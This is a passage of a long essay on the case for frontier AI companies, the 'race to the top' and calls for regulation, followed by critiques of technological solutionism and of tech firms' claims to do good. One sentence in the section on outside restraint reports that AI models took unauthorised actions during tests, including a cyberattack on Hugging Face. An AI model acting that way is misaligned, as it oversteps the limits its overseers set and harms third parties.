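OpenAI's founders started their lab in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google to control advanced AI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they had lost trust in its leaders. Both groups may have been right to be distrustful, but each added another competitor to the field of AI development.

The argument can justify any number of new companies, because anyone who distrusts the existing ones and trusts themselves has the same reason to start another. If five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong. The argument also selects for overconfidence, since people who doubt their own judgment are more likely to stay out.

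The usual answer is that the race had already begun by 2021, so Anthropic's founders could only choose whether it would include a careful company. This describes their position fairly, but OpenAI's founders have a weaker claim to the same argument, because there was much less of a race to join in 2015.

As a remedy, OpenAI promised in its Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This could turn several competing projects into one at the most dangerous moment. But OpenAI would decide which rivals counted as value-aligned, and a company founded out of distrust of a rival may never accept that any rival qualifies. Altman (2026) does not repeat the promise in *Our principles*, as Euronews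 (2026) noted, although he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with other AGI projects before going further.

Anthropic had a chance to reduce the number of competitors in November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. According to Dubach, the board offered Amodei the job or a merger with Anthropic, and he declined both. Dubach reads the refusal as a sign that Amodei was serious about safety, because he gave up so much by refusing. Someone who took the four premises literally might have expected him to accept, because a merger would have put two frontier companies under one careful management. Amodei may have doubted that a merger would work when OpenAI's staff were threatening to quit.

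### The researchers who left

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprinted his statement, in which he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves. He called this "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

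Coxon objects partly that Anthropic's employees would be taking a risk on behalf of billions of people who never agreed to it, even if the comparison of safety and speed favoured Anthropic. The formula above leaves out this objection because it counts only outcomes. Coxon also disputed the outcomes. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he gave up his equity to leave and told her, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." If he is right, the careful company's own risk rises towards that of its rivals.

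*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of this. Evan Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because they fear "less responsible" competitors and because they face commercial pressure. The official argument also rests on the fear of competitors, but it treats revenue only as a way to pay for influence, whereas Marks listed commercial pressure as a reason to keep building.

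A month later, Yoshua Bengio published an appeal, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind current AI, addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He admitted that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He acknowledged real reasons to stay, above all the information and resources that insiders have. But he rejected the claim that America must build AI before China does, and each American company's claim that it must build AI before the others do, because none of them is prepared to do so safely.

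This case assumes that it matters who builds AI, but if nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, a careful builder is only slightly safer than a careless one. If the careful company's risk in the invented example were 9.5 percent instead of 5, its entry would lower the overall risk by only 0.2 percentage points, and a speed-up of about ten weeks would cancel that gain.

Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the Montreal non-profit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. LawZero will test whether safety research needs a business that sells frontier models. That public funding is less than a hundredth of what Anthropic raised in its February round, so if Anthropic is right that safety research needs the largest models, LawZero may be unable to study the systems that matter most.

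The best reply to Bengio is that if his readers took his advice and left, the companies would keep competing to build AI, with fewer people inside who worry about it. His advice makes sense if the departures slow the companies down, or if the people who leave do more good elsewhere. Benton expects they will do more good elsewhere. He left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems, because he thinks companies will not hold back as long as outsiders cannot see what they are doing.

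### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders say that the company's presence makes rivals safer, an effect they call a "race to the top". TeamDay's *Inside Anthropic*, a summary of a discussion among the co-founders, describes two ways this could work. Customers dislike models that make things up or are easy to trick into misbehaving, so a safer model sells better and rivals have to match it. And when one company publishes its safety rules, regulators and other companies' employees and customers can ask why those companies have none. Amodei writes that other companies have adopted parts of Constitutional AI.

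Defenders most often cite the safety framework as their example. In this document, a company says which dangerous abilities it will test for and what protections it will then require. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Dubach agrees that the three share features, but points out that the companies may have developed them in parallel under similar regulatory pressure.

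It is hard to rule out that the companies developed their safety policies in parallel, because they had so much in common. The British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. DeepMind published its framework days before a later summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies promised to write their own. The companies also hire from one another and read the same research, so an idea can reach all of them without any of them copying a competitor. One company would have been first even without influencing the rest, so Anthropic's being first is weak evidence that the others followed it.

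Better evidence of influence would be a rival's framework that reproduced Anthropic's more arbitrary choices, such as an odd threshold or an unusual category, because pressures common to all the companies would not easily explain the match. Internal emails or testimony from former staff could show that a company acted because Anthropic had. Researchers could also look for practices that no government or customer had asked for and check whether rivals adopted them soon after Anthropic published them. They would then need to check whether the rivals changed their conduct as well as their documents.

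Dubach suggests comparing how quickly safety practices and new capabilities spread between companies. If capabilities spread faster, he argues, the race to the top becomes a story Anthropic tells about itself, and in May 2026 he thought the evidence leaned that way. His test is sensible but strict, since in the invented example a fairly modest amount of copying was enough to justify a three-year speed-up.

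Rivals can also influence careful companies. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that Anthropic narrowed its promise to delay dangerous models, so that it applies only while the company believes it has a significant lead. The article also reports that after Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, the Defense Department cut its use of Claude. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics say its agreement leaves wide room for military use. The episode supports the companies' claim that someone else will step in, but it weakens the case for a race to the top, because a rival gained business from Anthropic's refusal.

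### Calls for outside restraint

Amodei accepts that the worst companies could endanger everyone however well the best ones behave, and writes that "the only solution is legislation". Anthropic supported two state laws that require frontier companies to be more open about safety, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and both passed. He also argues that the chip controls in his entente strategy would give democracies a few years' lead, which they could use to build AI more carefully. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) thought these remedies were more worth reading than the warnings.

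Defenders count this influence on policy as a benefit of being at the frontier, since legislators listen to people who build the technology. Legislators probably do, but it is hard to know whether the two laws would have failed without Anthropic. In January, Amodei wrote that American policymakers had largely rejected the proposals that mattered most to him. Bengio addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026 without the backing of a frontier company, and he says Altman and Amodei gave very similar speeches.

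By then many people inside the companies were asking to be slowed down. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July calling for ways to deliberately slow the automation of AI development. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

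These appeals fit the companies' argument. A company that believes it would lose influence by slowing down alone should want a rule that slows everyone. It also has a legal reason to go to the government, since Benton notes that companies could face antitrust liability if they agreed among themselves to hold back.

But it is much easier for companies to ask for rules than to obey them. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training over the summer, after their models took unauthorised actions during tests, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside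 audits in Massachusetts and other states. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, blames the companies for the race, and argues that it might not have escalated if they had pushed years ago to turn their voluntary promises into law.

The Trump administration answered the calls for restraint with the companies' own reasoning. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, because "the Chinese won't pause". Amodei had made the same point about authoritarian countries eight months earlier.

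## The objection that social problems are not technical problems

Zuckerberg promised that governments would answer more directly to their citizens, and Rosenstein told technologists that they could end poverty. Both assumed that technology can solve social and political problems. Morozov thinks solutionists often misdescribe the problem before they build anything. La Vie des idées (2014), a French review, made the same criticism and called solutionism an exaggerated, simplistic version of the engineer's traditional outlook.

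### From the tool to the problem

Morozov explained his argument to a general audience in an April 2013 talk hosted by Joanne Myers, which the Carnegie Council in New York published as *To Save Everything, Click Here*. A budgeting app offered as the answer to low pay illustrates all four steps of the argument.

Such apps can be useful. Tridimas (2022) reported that more people in Britain downloaded them when inflation reached a 30-year high. One Welsh civil servant whose water bill had gone down used her app to set aside the savings for gas and electricity. But suppose a cleaner takes home £1,500 a month and spends £1,600. If the app finds a forgotten subscription and an avoidable bank charge that together come to £60 a month, she is still £40 short. A raise of £1 an hour would bring her £150 a month before tax if she works 150 hours.

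Morozov first argues that people define a problem by the tools they have to solve it. A phone can sort the cleaner's spending but can't raise her wages, so the app's developers describe her trouble as bad budgeting. He told Schüll that cheap sensors and smartphones had created "problems we can suddenly see". His main example in the talk was Google Now, an app that recorded how far its users walked each month. He expected politicians worried about obesity to like it because they would have to do so little themselves. But some people don't walk because there is "nowhere to go except for the mall and the highway", and they need pavements more than a record of how far they walked.

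Solutionists assume that efficiency is the goal. Designers in Germany and Britain built BinCam, a kitchen bin with a smartphone in its lid that photographed what people threw away. Freelancers judged whether the household had recycled correctly, and the results went to Facebook, where friends competed for points. If recycling rises, the designers have succeeded by their own measure. Morozov objected that people used to recycle because they thought it was right. Someone who learns to recycle for points may walk past litter on the pavement because picking it up earns none.

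He gave no measurements, but this sort of thing does happen. In a study published in 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini followed Israeli day-care centres that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for. They kept coming late after the centres dropped the fine.

Treating a social problem as technical also hides conflicts of interest. The cleaner's employer would have to pay for her raise, and no one can calculate what she should earn without first deciding how much each side's interests count. With the app, she adjusts to the income she has and her employer changes nothing. Morozov complains that such apps "regulate the citizen" and leave industry alone. Governments can go further and make the adjustment compulsory. Morozov described a British think tank's proposal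 to cut benefits for obese people who did not exercise, and to check on them through the smartcards they swiped at the gym.

Some software about pay treats unpaid wages as a dispute between worker and employer. New America's *We Need to Protect Low Income Workers* describes Jornalero, an app in which low-wage workers, many of them undocumented immigrants, record their hours and their employer's details. A workers' organisation contacts employers who do not pay, and the records can support a legal complaint. The app therefore depends on organisers and on a law that entitles workers to the money.

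In the last step, solutionists remove inefficiencies that serve a purpose. Morozov calls such apparent vices "virtues in disguise" in a passage of his book printed by Policy Options. The cleaner's app might flag the £20 she lends a neighbour as waste, although the loan may be why the neighbour minds her children when she gets an extra shift. Morozov's own example was parking meters in Santa Monica that wiped any unused time when a car left. He suggested letting departing drivers choose whether to give their minutes to the next driver or to the city, so that they would think about who pays for parking. Christine Rosen, in *The Imperfectionist* in The New Atlantis, doubted that a parking meter would make anyone more reflective about the rest of life. Morozov would also be using technology to try to improve citizens, which is close to what he criticises.

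The four steps describe a mistake but don't show how common it is. Technology Liberation Front's *People are smarter than they look* (2013) agreed that technologists like to solve things that aren't really problems, but argued that Morozov overestimated the effect on society. One of Morozov's examples, LivesOn, promised to tweet on behalf of the dead but had not yet launched. Schüll, who had spent time with people who track their own sleep, diet and moods, told him that most of them were more playful and self-critical than he had suggested. He had relied on the movement's manifestos and conceded that this might be unfair.

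So that he can write, Morozov locks his phone and internet cable in a safe with a timer, along with the screwdrivers he could use to open it. Schüll called this a perfect example of a technological solution that burdens the individual and leaves the system alone. Morozov admitted that one could say so, and replied that he used the time he saved to criticise solutions like his safe. His reply was a joke, but it implies that a tool can be worth having even if it does nothing about the cause of the problem.

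### What other critics add

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had offered a psychological explanation of the habit in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). A programmer, he wrote, creates a small world and its laws, and everything in it obeys him more exactly than any army ever obeyed a general. People used to such control may prefer problems that allow it to problems that don't, such as wage disputes. Weizenbaum also thought that computers had protected old institutions from change. By the middle of the century, American banks and government agencies had more paperwork than their clerks could process, and they might have had to reorganise or decentralise. Computers let them carry on much as before. Nobody can check what those institutions would have done otherwise, but his argument explains how a technology described as revolutionary can help preserve existing institutions.

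Kentaro Toyama, who co-founded Microsoft's research laboratory in India, made a more testable claim based on his work there. In *Geek Heresy* (2015), he recalled that educational software worked well in schools with committed teachers but did little or nothing in badly run ones. He concluded that technology amplifies the capacity and intent people already have, and does not supply either where it is missing. For example, if a program raised the scores of schools that used it by half, a school scoring 80 would rise to 120 and one scoring 20 would rise to 30, widening the gap between them from 60 points to 90. A school whose staff never switched the computers on would gain nothing. Technology can also amplify harmful intent, such as by helping a corrupt official take bribes faster.

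If Toyama is right, the same tool will have very different effects in different places and will usually help the strong most. Trials of laptops and phone apps can test both predictions. His claim is harder to test when a technology succeeds in unpromising conditions. Mobile money reached many Kenyans who had never had a bank account, so it arguably supplied a capacity they lacked. Toyama could answer that they already wanted to send money home and had relatives to send it to. But if he can always find the necessary intent afterwards, no result could count against his claim. The claim is most useful when someone measures the capacity of schools or clinics before the equipment arrives.

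Meredith Broussard, a data journalist, coined the word "technochauvinism" in *Artificial Unintelligence* (2018) for the belief that technology is always the solution. She linked it to the idea that computers are more objective than people and so make fairer decisions. Her best example is software she wrote to find out whether Philadelphia's public schools had the textbooks that matched the state's standardised tests. Many did not, and the district's records were unreliable because schools had too few staff to keep them up to date. Her program could reveal the shortage, but fixing it required money and people.

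*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), by Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and three co-authors, listed five traps for computer scientists who try to make algorithms fair, such as the algorithms that help judges decide which defendants to release before trial. The "solutionism trap" is the failure to consider that the best solution may not involve technology. The other four are mistakes in how people design or transfer a system, and better modelling can reduce them. But researchers who keep improving the model may never ask whether they should build it. Selbst and his co-authors wrote that starting with technology may be a mistake in two situations: when people disagree politically about what is fair or their views are changing, because a system would lock in one answer, and when the social setting is too complex to model.

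Their advice requires knowledge that engineers seldom gain in training. Tom Slee, in a mostly sympathetic review of Morozov, connected this to a picture of society as a network of free individuals with no institutions. Anyone who accepts that picture has little use for the social sciences apart from economics, and so would have no reason to ask a sociologist why the textbooks were missing.

### Quick help and slow reform

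Weinberg argued in 1966 that a technological fix works sooner than an attempt to change how people behave, which is an answer to much of this. The cleaner is short of money this month, and a campaign for higher pay may take years. If the campaign takes three years, the app saves her £2,160 in that time. Few people would tell her to go without the app so that her hardship stayed visible.

Critics worry that the app will prolong the campaign, because a minister can point to it and do nothing. This could happen, but leaving tax aside, she would be worse off by the time the raise arrived only if the app had delayed it by over two years. A delay looks worse for workers who never downloaded the app, since they would also miss out on higher pay but would save nothing from the app. The dispute between Weinberg and his critics is therefore largely about whether a fix replaces reform or comes before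 it, which probably varies from case to case. Sometimes a fix makes reform easier. For example, a government may be more confident about setting stricter pollution limits when condensers and filters are cheap.

Defenders of AI make Weinberg's argument when they say that chatbots can give medical advice to people who can't see a doctor. In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) reply that a real need does not make the product beneficial, effective or worth its drawbacks. They complain that people who point this out are accused of not caring about the need. They are right that the lack of doctors doesn't prove that the chatbot helps, but a company selling it doesn't prove that it fails either. Whether it helps depends on how it compares with what those patients would otherwise get, which is often nothing.

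*Evgeny Morozov is Not Impressed* (2013), published by ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, summarised solutionism as the belief that the world needs fixing. On that definition, opposing solutionism would make Morozov "a critic of everyone else". The summary is unfair to him, since he supports many of the solutionists' causes. But it shows how easily people can use the word to accuse anyone who tries to improve anything.

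Jason Crawford tried to give the word "solutionism" a positive meaning in a 2021 essay for MIT Technology Review. He argued that optimists who expect things to turn out well can become complacent, and pessimists can give up. A solutionist, in his sense, believes that problems are serious but that people can solve them if they work at it. The British chemist William Crookes fits this description. He warned in 1898 that the world would run short of wheat as natural fertiliser ran out, and urged chemists to learn to take nitrogen from the air. Within fifteen years a German factory was doing so on an industrial scale.

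Crawford's defence succeeds partly because he changes the definition of solutionism. He agrees that it is wrong to think technology can fix every problem, and he drops any assumption about what form a solution must take, so a minimum wage or a trade union would count. Morozov could accept most of that, but they would still disagree about how often the answer is a new technology, and Crawford's essay gives no general way to tell.

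### When a technological fix works

Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, and the economist Richard Nelson proposed such a test in *Three rules for technological fixes*, published in Nature in 2008. Nelson had been thinking about the question since the 1970s, when he asked why a country that could land people on the moon could not solve the problems of its inner cities. Their rules are these:

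1. The technology must largely contain the cause-and-effect relationship that connects the problem to its solution.
2. People must be able to judge its effects by criteria that are fairly clear and uncontroversial.
3. Research is most likely to help when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

Vaccination passes all three tests. Once a nurse has injected the measles vaccine, the child's immune system builds protection, even if the clinic is badly run and the parents don't know how vaccines work. Everyone can agree on whether the child later catches measles. Researchers who want a better vaccine can start from ones that already work.

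Teaching children to read is much less suited to a technical fix than vaccination is. No device can teach a child to read by itself, because learning depends on the teacher, the child, the family and the school. People also disagree about what to measure, since a child can sound out words without following a story. And a method that works in one classroom may fail in another, so researchers have no standard method to improve. Sarewitz and Nelson concluded that research and development could do far more for vaccination than for reading, regardless of how important each is.

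They may have been a little too pessimistic about reading. In 2000 the National Reading Panel, convened at the request of the US Congress, reported an effect size of about 0.4 for systematic phonics, which teaches children how letters stand for sounds. That is a respectable gain from research, but teachers have to deliver phonics, and some do it badly. Vaccination also depends on people, up to the moment of the injection. The measles vaccine still works, but some parents refuse it, and in 2025 the United States had more measles cases than in any year since 1992, mostly among unvaccinated people.

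Whether a product passes these rules also depends on how someone states the problem. The budgeting app fails the first rule as an answer to low pay, because it doesn't raise anyone's income. It does well as an answer to overdraft charges, because it can warn the cleaner before her balance reaches zero, and anyone can count the charges. A company can therefore pass the test by choosing a narrower problem, a move Morozov warned about. This does no harm if the company claims credit only for addressing the narrower problem.

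### Solving problems and understanding them

This objection has been raised even in mathematics, where problems are as neatly defined as they can be. In September 2026, Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject. A week earlier, AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in the field (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*). The medallists accepted that AI could now solve such problems, but they objected to AI companies using famous ones as a benchmark, because "solving problems is only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

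Their case depends on what mathematicians used to gain from solving a problem besides the answer. A famous problem had gone unsolved for so long that whoever solved it almost certainly had a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the proof, until it was fit for a textbook. Supervisors also gave students problems to train them. If AI supplies proofs faster than people can absorb them, mathematicians may get the answers without the ideas and the training. By Sarewitz and Nelson's rules, proving theorems is close to an ideal target for technology, since a proof is either valid or not and software can often check it. Understanding fails the second rule because mathematicians have no agreed way to measure it.

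Tim Gowers, another Fields medallist, did not sign the letter. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) recalled trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers and later understood that topic much better than he would have otherwise. So he agreed that people learn from problems they don't solve. But he thought that while some mathematicians use problems as a means to understanding, others, including him, want understanding as a means to solving problems. He did not want to tell the second group that their temperament was wrong.

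In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argued that standards of understanding have always changed, and that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested. He compared famous problems to finding longitude at sea, once a great scientific challenge and now something a satellite receiver does. The comparison assumes that mathematicians only want the answer, which the medallists deny. Sailors wanted to know their position and lost nothing they cared about when a device could find it for them, but a mathematician who wants to know why a theorem is true gets less from learning only that it is true.

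M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agreed with the medallists about understanding but thought they had been too easy on their own profession. Universities had rewarded mathematicians for publishing results long before AI companies became interested, and he found it strange to "blame machines for becoming extraordinarily efficient" at producing them. His point complicates Morozov's story, because mathematicians were already using published results as a proxy for understanding when they awarded jobs and prizes. The AI companies did not invent that proxy to suit their tool. It had worked tolerably well as long as a person had to understand something to get a result.

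The economist Joshua Gans suggested in *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026) that this kind of loss is familiar. He recalled going to the library for one book and finding a better one beside it, which stopped happening when people began to search online. Few people would give up online search to get that back. The mathematicians fear a larger loss, because the by-product in their case includes the training of the next generation.

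### Institutions and the pace of change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to improve quickly and transform society. But they argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of its effects more than progress in AI itself will. They call the opposing belief, that superintelligence will overcome these obstacles, technological determinism. They attribute it to many AI chief executives and to critics of the industry who think mainly about slowing AI down. They cite Amodei's prediction of a century's progress in a few years, though the label fits him only partly, since his essay also discusses what would slow AI down.

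Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They cited a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed about two thirds of cases in real hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its apparent predictions depended on doctors having already spotted the illness. A better model might avoid that error, but hospitals would still need time to find out whether it does.

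In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and his co-authors also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had frontier AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with better models, so the result may soon change. The gap resembles the one between vaccination and reading, since progress comes faster where people agree on what success looks like.

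Kapoor and his co-authors also criticize people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They mention resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. Someone who hears that AI will soon cure most diseases may answer that clinical trials take years, and leave it there. Kapoor and his co-authors would ask whether trials could be faster, for instance by simulating some of the testing on computers. They accept that technology can be part of the answer, but say regulators have to change as well.

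Morozov would first ask what purpose the delay in drug trials serves. Some delay is needed to catch side effects that appear only after patients have taken a drug for a year. Other delays come from slow paperwork or hospitals that recruit too few patients, and these don't make patients safer. A reformer has to separate the two kinds, which takes people who know how trials work as well as people who know what AI can do.

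## The objection that claims to do good protect wealth and power

Critics argue that technology companies with a reputation for doing good get lighter rules, lower taxes and less scrutiny than they otherwise would, whether or not they deserve the reputation. Someone who loves Google search could accept this objection, because it concerns what Google gains from its reputation rather than the quality of its products. Critics also see mixed motives in the way technology companies describe themselves. Similarly, a company that wants regulators to approve its products faster may be right that the delay helps nobody, but it will also make money if they agree.

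### What a company gains from a mission

Nachtwey and Seidl think that beliefs such as solutionism do three things for a business, which they call legitimation, motivation and orientation.

Legitimation wins over outsiders. For example, they say Uber easily won over regulators by promising to help with large social problems such as safety, harassment and transport. They quote Bill de Blasio, then mayor of New York, who said that Silicon Valley's "technology-religion" had pushed away the idea of regulation "very effectively".

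De Blasio knew this from experience, but Uber also used cruder methods in its dispute with him. In 2015 he proposed a cap on new ride-hailing cars. Uber argued that it served neighbourhoods that taxis avoided. It also hired lobbyists, bought television advertisements and added a "de Blasio" view to its app, which showed customers the long waits it predicted under the cap. The city backed down, but passed a cap in 2018. Uber's argument about neighbourhoods was one part of an expensive campaign, and nobody can say how much it contributed to the city's decision to back down in 2015.

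A company's claim to do good can motivate its employees. Managers can use pay and threats to make people do their jobs, but those methods are less effective at getting them to show initiative. People who think they are improving the world will often do more than their managers ask. Nachtwey and Seidl interviewed Google employees in California and Europe and found that many believed in the company's mission, or once had. But such employees also expect their leaders to believe in it. Nachtwey and Seidl cite a report that meetings of Google's top executives sometimes stopped when someone asked, "Wait, is this evil?"

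Orientation helps leaders choose when they can't calculate which option will pay best. In 2006 Zuckerberg refused to sell Facebook to Yahoo for about $1 billion. He later explained that a company could affect the world "not just as a business but as a steward of humanity". Nachtwey and Seidl think he would arguably have sold if he had only wanted money. This is doubtful, because a founder who only wanted money would also have refused if he expected the company to grow. Investors valued Facebook at about $104 billion when it went public six years later. But nobody could have calculated that value in 2006, so Zuckerberg had to rely on some belief about the future, and the one he gave was about a company's effect on the world.

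Turner noticed similar reasoning when he spent time inside Google in about 2007. People there started from "Don't be evil" and asked what was good. They decided that information was good because it empowers people, and that whatever was good for Google was good for people because Google provides information. Turner thought they sincerely wanted to save the world but got that wish "a bit tangled up" with the wish to do well for the company. Nachtwey and Seidl add that the belief led Google towards maps, books and news, which proved very profitable.

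The reasoning goes wrong because Google also collects information. When a woman searches for the symptoms of an illness, she learns about the illness and Google learns about her. What Google learns may not help her, but an employee who reasons this way will count it as good too, and will find it hard to conclude that Google should ever collect less. Turner was recalling a visit ten years earlier, so his account doesn't show how many employees thought like this.

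### Reforms that cost the winners nothing

The writer Anand Giridharadas makes the broader accusation that rich people who set out to change the world have taken charge of social change, and so can define it as something that never threatens them. Chicago Booth's *Winners Take All*, an excerpt from his 2018 book of that name, begins by reporting that since 1980 the average pre-tax income of the top tenth of Americans had doubled and that of the top 0.001 percent had risen more than sevenfold, while that of the bottom half had barely changed. Over the same period, those who gained most became unusually concerned about society's problems.

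He calls this the "Aspen Consensus", after the Aspen Institute, where business leaders meet to discuss such problems. According to Philanthropy Daily, he summed it up as the rule that people may ask the winners to "do more good" but must never tell them to "do less harm". Uber, for instance, presents itself as empowering poor people by letting them earn money as drivers. Many drivers might gain more from sick pay and a guaranteed minimum wage, but Uber would have to pay for those. In 2020 Uber and other app companies spent about $200 million on a successful ballot measure in California that let them keep treating drivers as contractors.

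Giridharadas considers the kinder interpretations that the rich may be doing their best, or that their help may be well meant but too small. He thinks their help also does harm, because it calms public anger and crowds out government action that would help everyone. Whether it does this harm depends on what governments would have done otherwise, as in the dispute over budgeting apps. His book can't settle that question because it consists largely of portraits of individuals.

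His examples are better at showing that people who give to the public also take from it. In an interview with CityLab (2018), he compared Jeff Bezos's promise of $2 billion, partly to help homeless families, with Amazon's request that cities compete to offer it tax breaks for a second headquarters. New York alone offered about $3 billion in incentives. Officials expected the new jobs to bring in more than that in taxes, so the incentives were not simply a loss to the public. Local politicians and unions objected anyway, and Amazon withdrew from New York in February 2019, five months after Bezos announced his gift. Any goodwill the gift earned the company was not enough to overcome the opposition.

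Giridharadas can be careless with numbers. The investor David Rubenstein helped pay for repairs to the Washington Monument. In remarks about him reported by Nonprofit Quarterly, Giridharadas said that a tax break for investment managers cost the government $18 billion a year, enough to repair the monument 1,200 times. In 2018 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that ending the tax break would raise about $14 billion over ten years. His point still holds, because that would pay for more than 90 repairs a year.

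Some rich people support changes that would cost them money. Buffett has asked Congress for years to raise taxes on people like him. Inside Philanthropy's *Is Elite Change Really a "Charade?"*, a mostly admiring review, criticized Giridharadas's book for giving an incomplete picture of the American upper class. Giridharadas thinks rich people could become "traitors to their class", for example by paying for campaigns against hidden offshore money.

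He told CityLab that they range from the naive to the shrewd, and he put Zuckerberg among the naive. He thought Zuckerberg would be "much less of a problem if he were driven by money". Someone who wants money may accept a rule that still lets him earn plenty, but someone who believes he is liberating humanity will see the same rule as an obstacle to that goal.

### Innovation as a reason for fewer rules

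Turner sees this idealism as partly tactical. If Silicon Valley can persuade Washington that it is the home of the future, it can also argue for deregulation by asking, "Why regulate the future?"

Shoshana Zuboff, who taught at Harvard Business School, makes the fullest case that technology companies use innovation as a defence against the law. She studies what she calls surveillance capitalism, where a company records people's private experience, uses it to predict what they will do and sells the predictions to other businesses. In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, she traces the practice to Google, whose revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. She argues that Google needed secrecy and an absence of law because users might have refused if asked.

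She also accuses its leaders of presenting business decisions as facts about technology. When people asked in 2009 why Google kept their search histories, Schmidt answered that "search engines including Google do retain this information for some time". But DuckDuckGo showed that a search engine can work without keeping such records, so Google was choosing to keep them.

In *It's not that we've failed to rein in Facebook and Google*, Zuboff (2019) collects examples of the defence. In 2011 Schmidt warned that governments would hold back innovation and said, "We'll move much faster than any government." Two years later Larry Page complained that "old institutions like the law" kept Google from building great things. In 2019 Nick Clegg, then a Facebook vice-president, called for new privacy rules and warned that a backlash could make it "almost impossible for tech to innovate properly" and leave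 China in the lead. A few weeks earlier, Zuckerberg and his deputy had ignored a summons from the Canadian parliament. Zuboff compares these arguments to those of nineteenth-century American industrialists, who said that the laws of evolution and capital made other laws unnecessary.

Page was partly right that the law was out of date. A 1986 American statute let the police read emails more than 180 days old without a warrant, because its drafters did not expect people to store email online for years. But an outdated law is a reason to write a better one, and Google itself campaigned to change this statute.

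Zuboff's quotations prove that executives made the argument, but not that it persuaded lawmakers, some of whom had other reasons to regulate the industry lightly. In 1996, two years before Google existed, Congress gave websites broad protection from lawsuits over their users' posts. Zuboff exaggerated when she wrote that governments had not yet tried to restrain these companies. The European Union's general privacy law had been in force for a year, and the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in the month her essay appeared.

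### Ethics staff, shares and founders

Companies under pressure can also respond with ethics programmes. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people who were responsible for ethics at large technology companies or had made it their personal mission. All worked, or had worked, at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a base or sizeable office in California. The researchers also drew on company documents and their observations at industry events.

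Metcalf and colleagues found three beliefs that limited what the ethics staff could do. The first was meritocracy, the belief that people succeed in the industry because they are the most able. It led companies to trust engineers with moral questions and to dismiss legislators who got technical details wrong. The second was solutionism, which led people to look for a checklist or toolkit that would settle ethical problems permanently. The third, which the researchers call market fundamentalism, was the belief that the market will recognise and reward the best products. The ethics staff felt that they could propose only what would not hurt profits. One executive feared that a company would be at a disadvantage if it followed rules that "kind of don't even exist".

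The interviews also show how ethics washing can happen among people who mean well. At industry workshops, the researchers routinely heard speakers describe ethics as self-regulation that would stave off government rules. One engineer admitted that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results". Metcalf and colleagues accept that ethics staff want to do good, but worry that a team will complete its checklist, conclude that it has dealt with ethics and launch much the same product.

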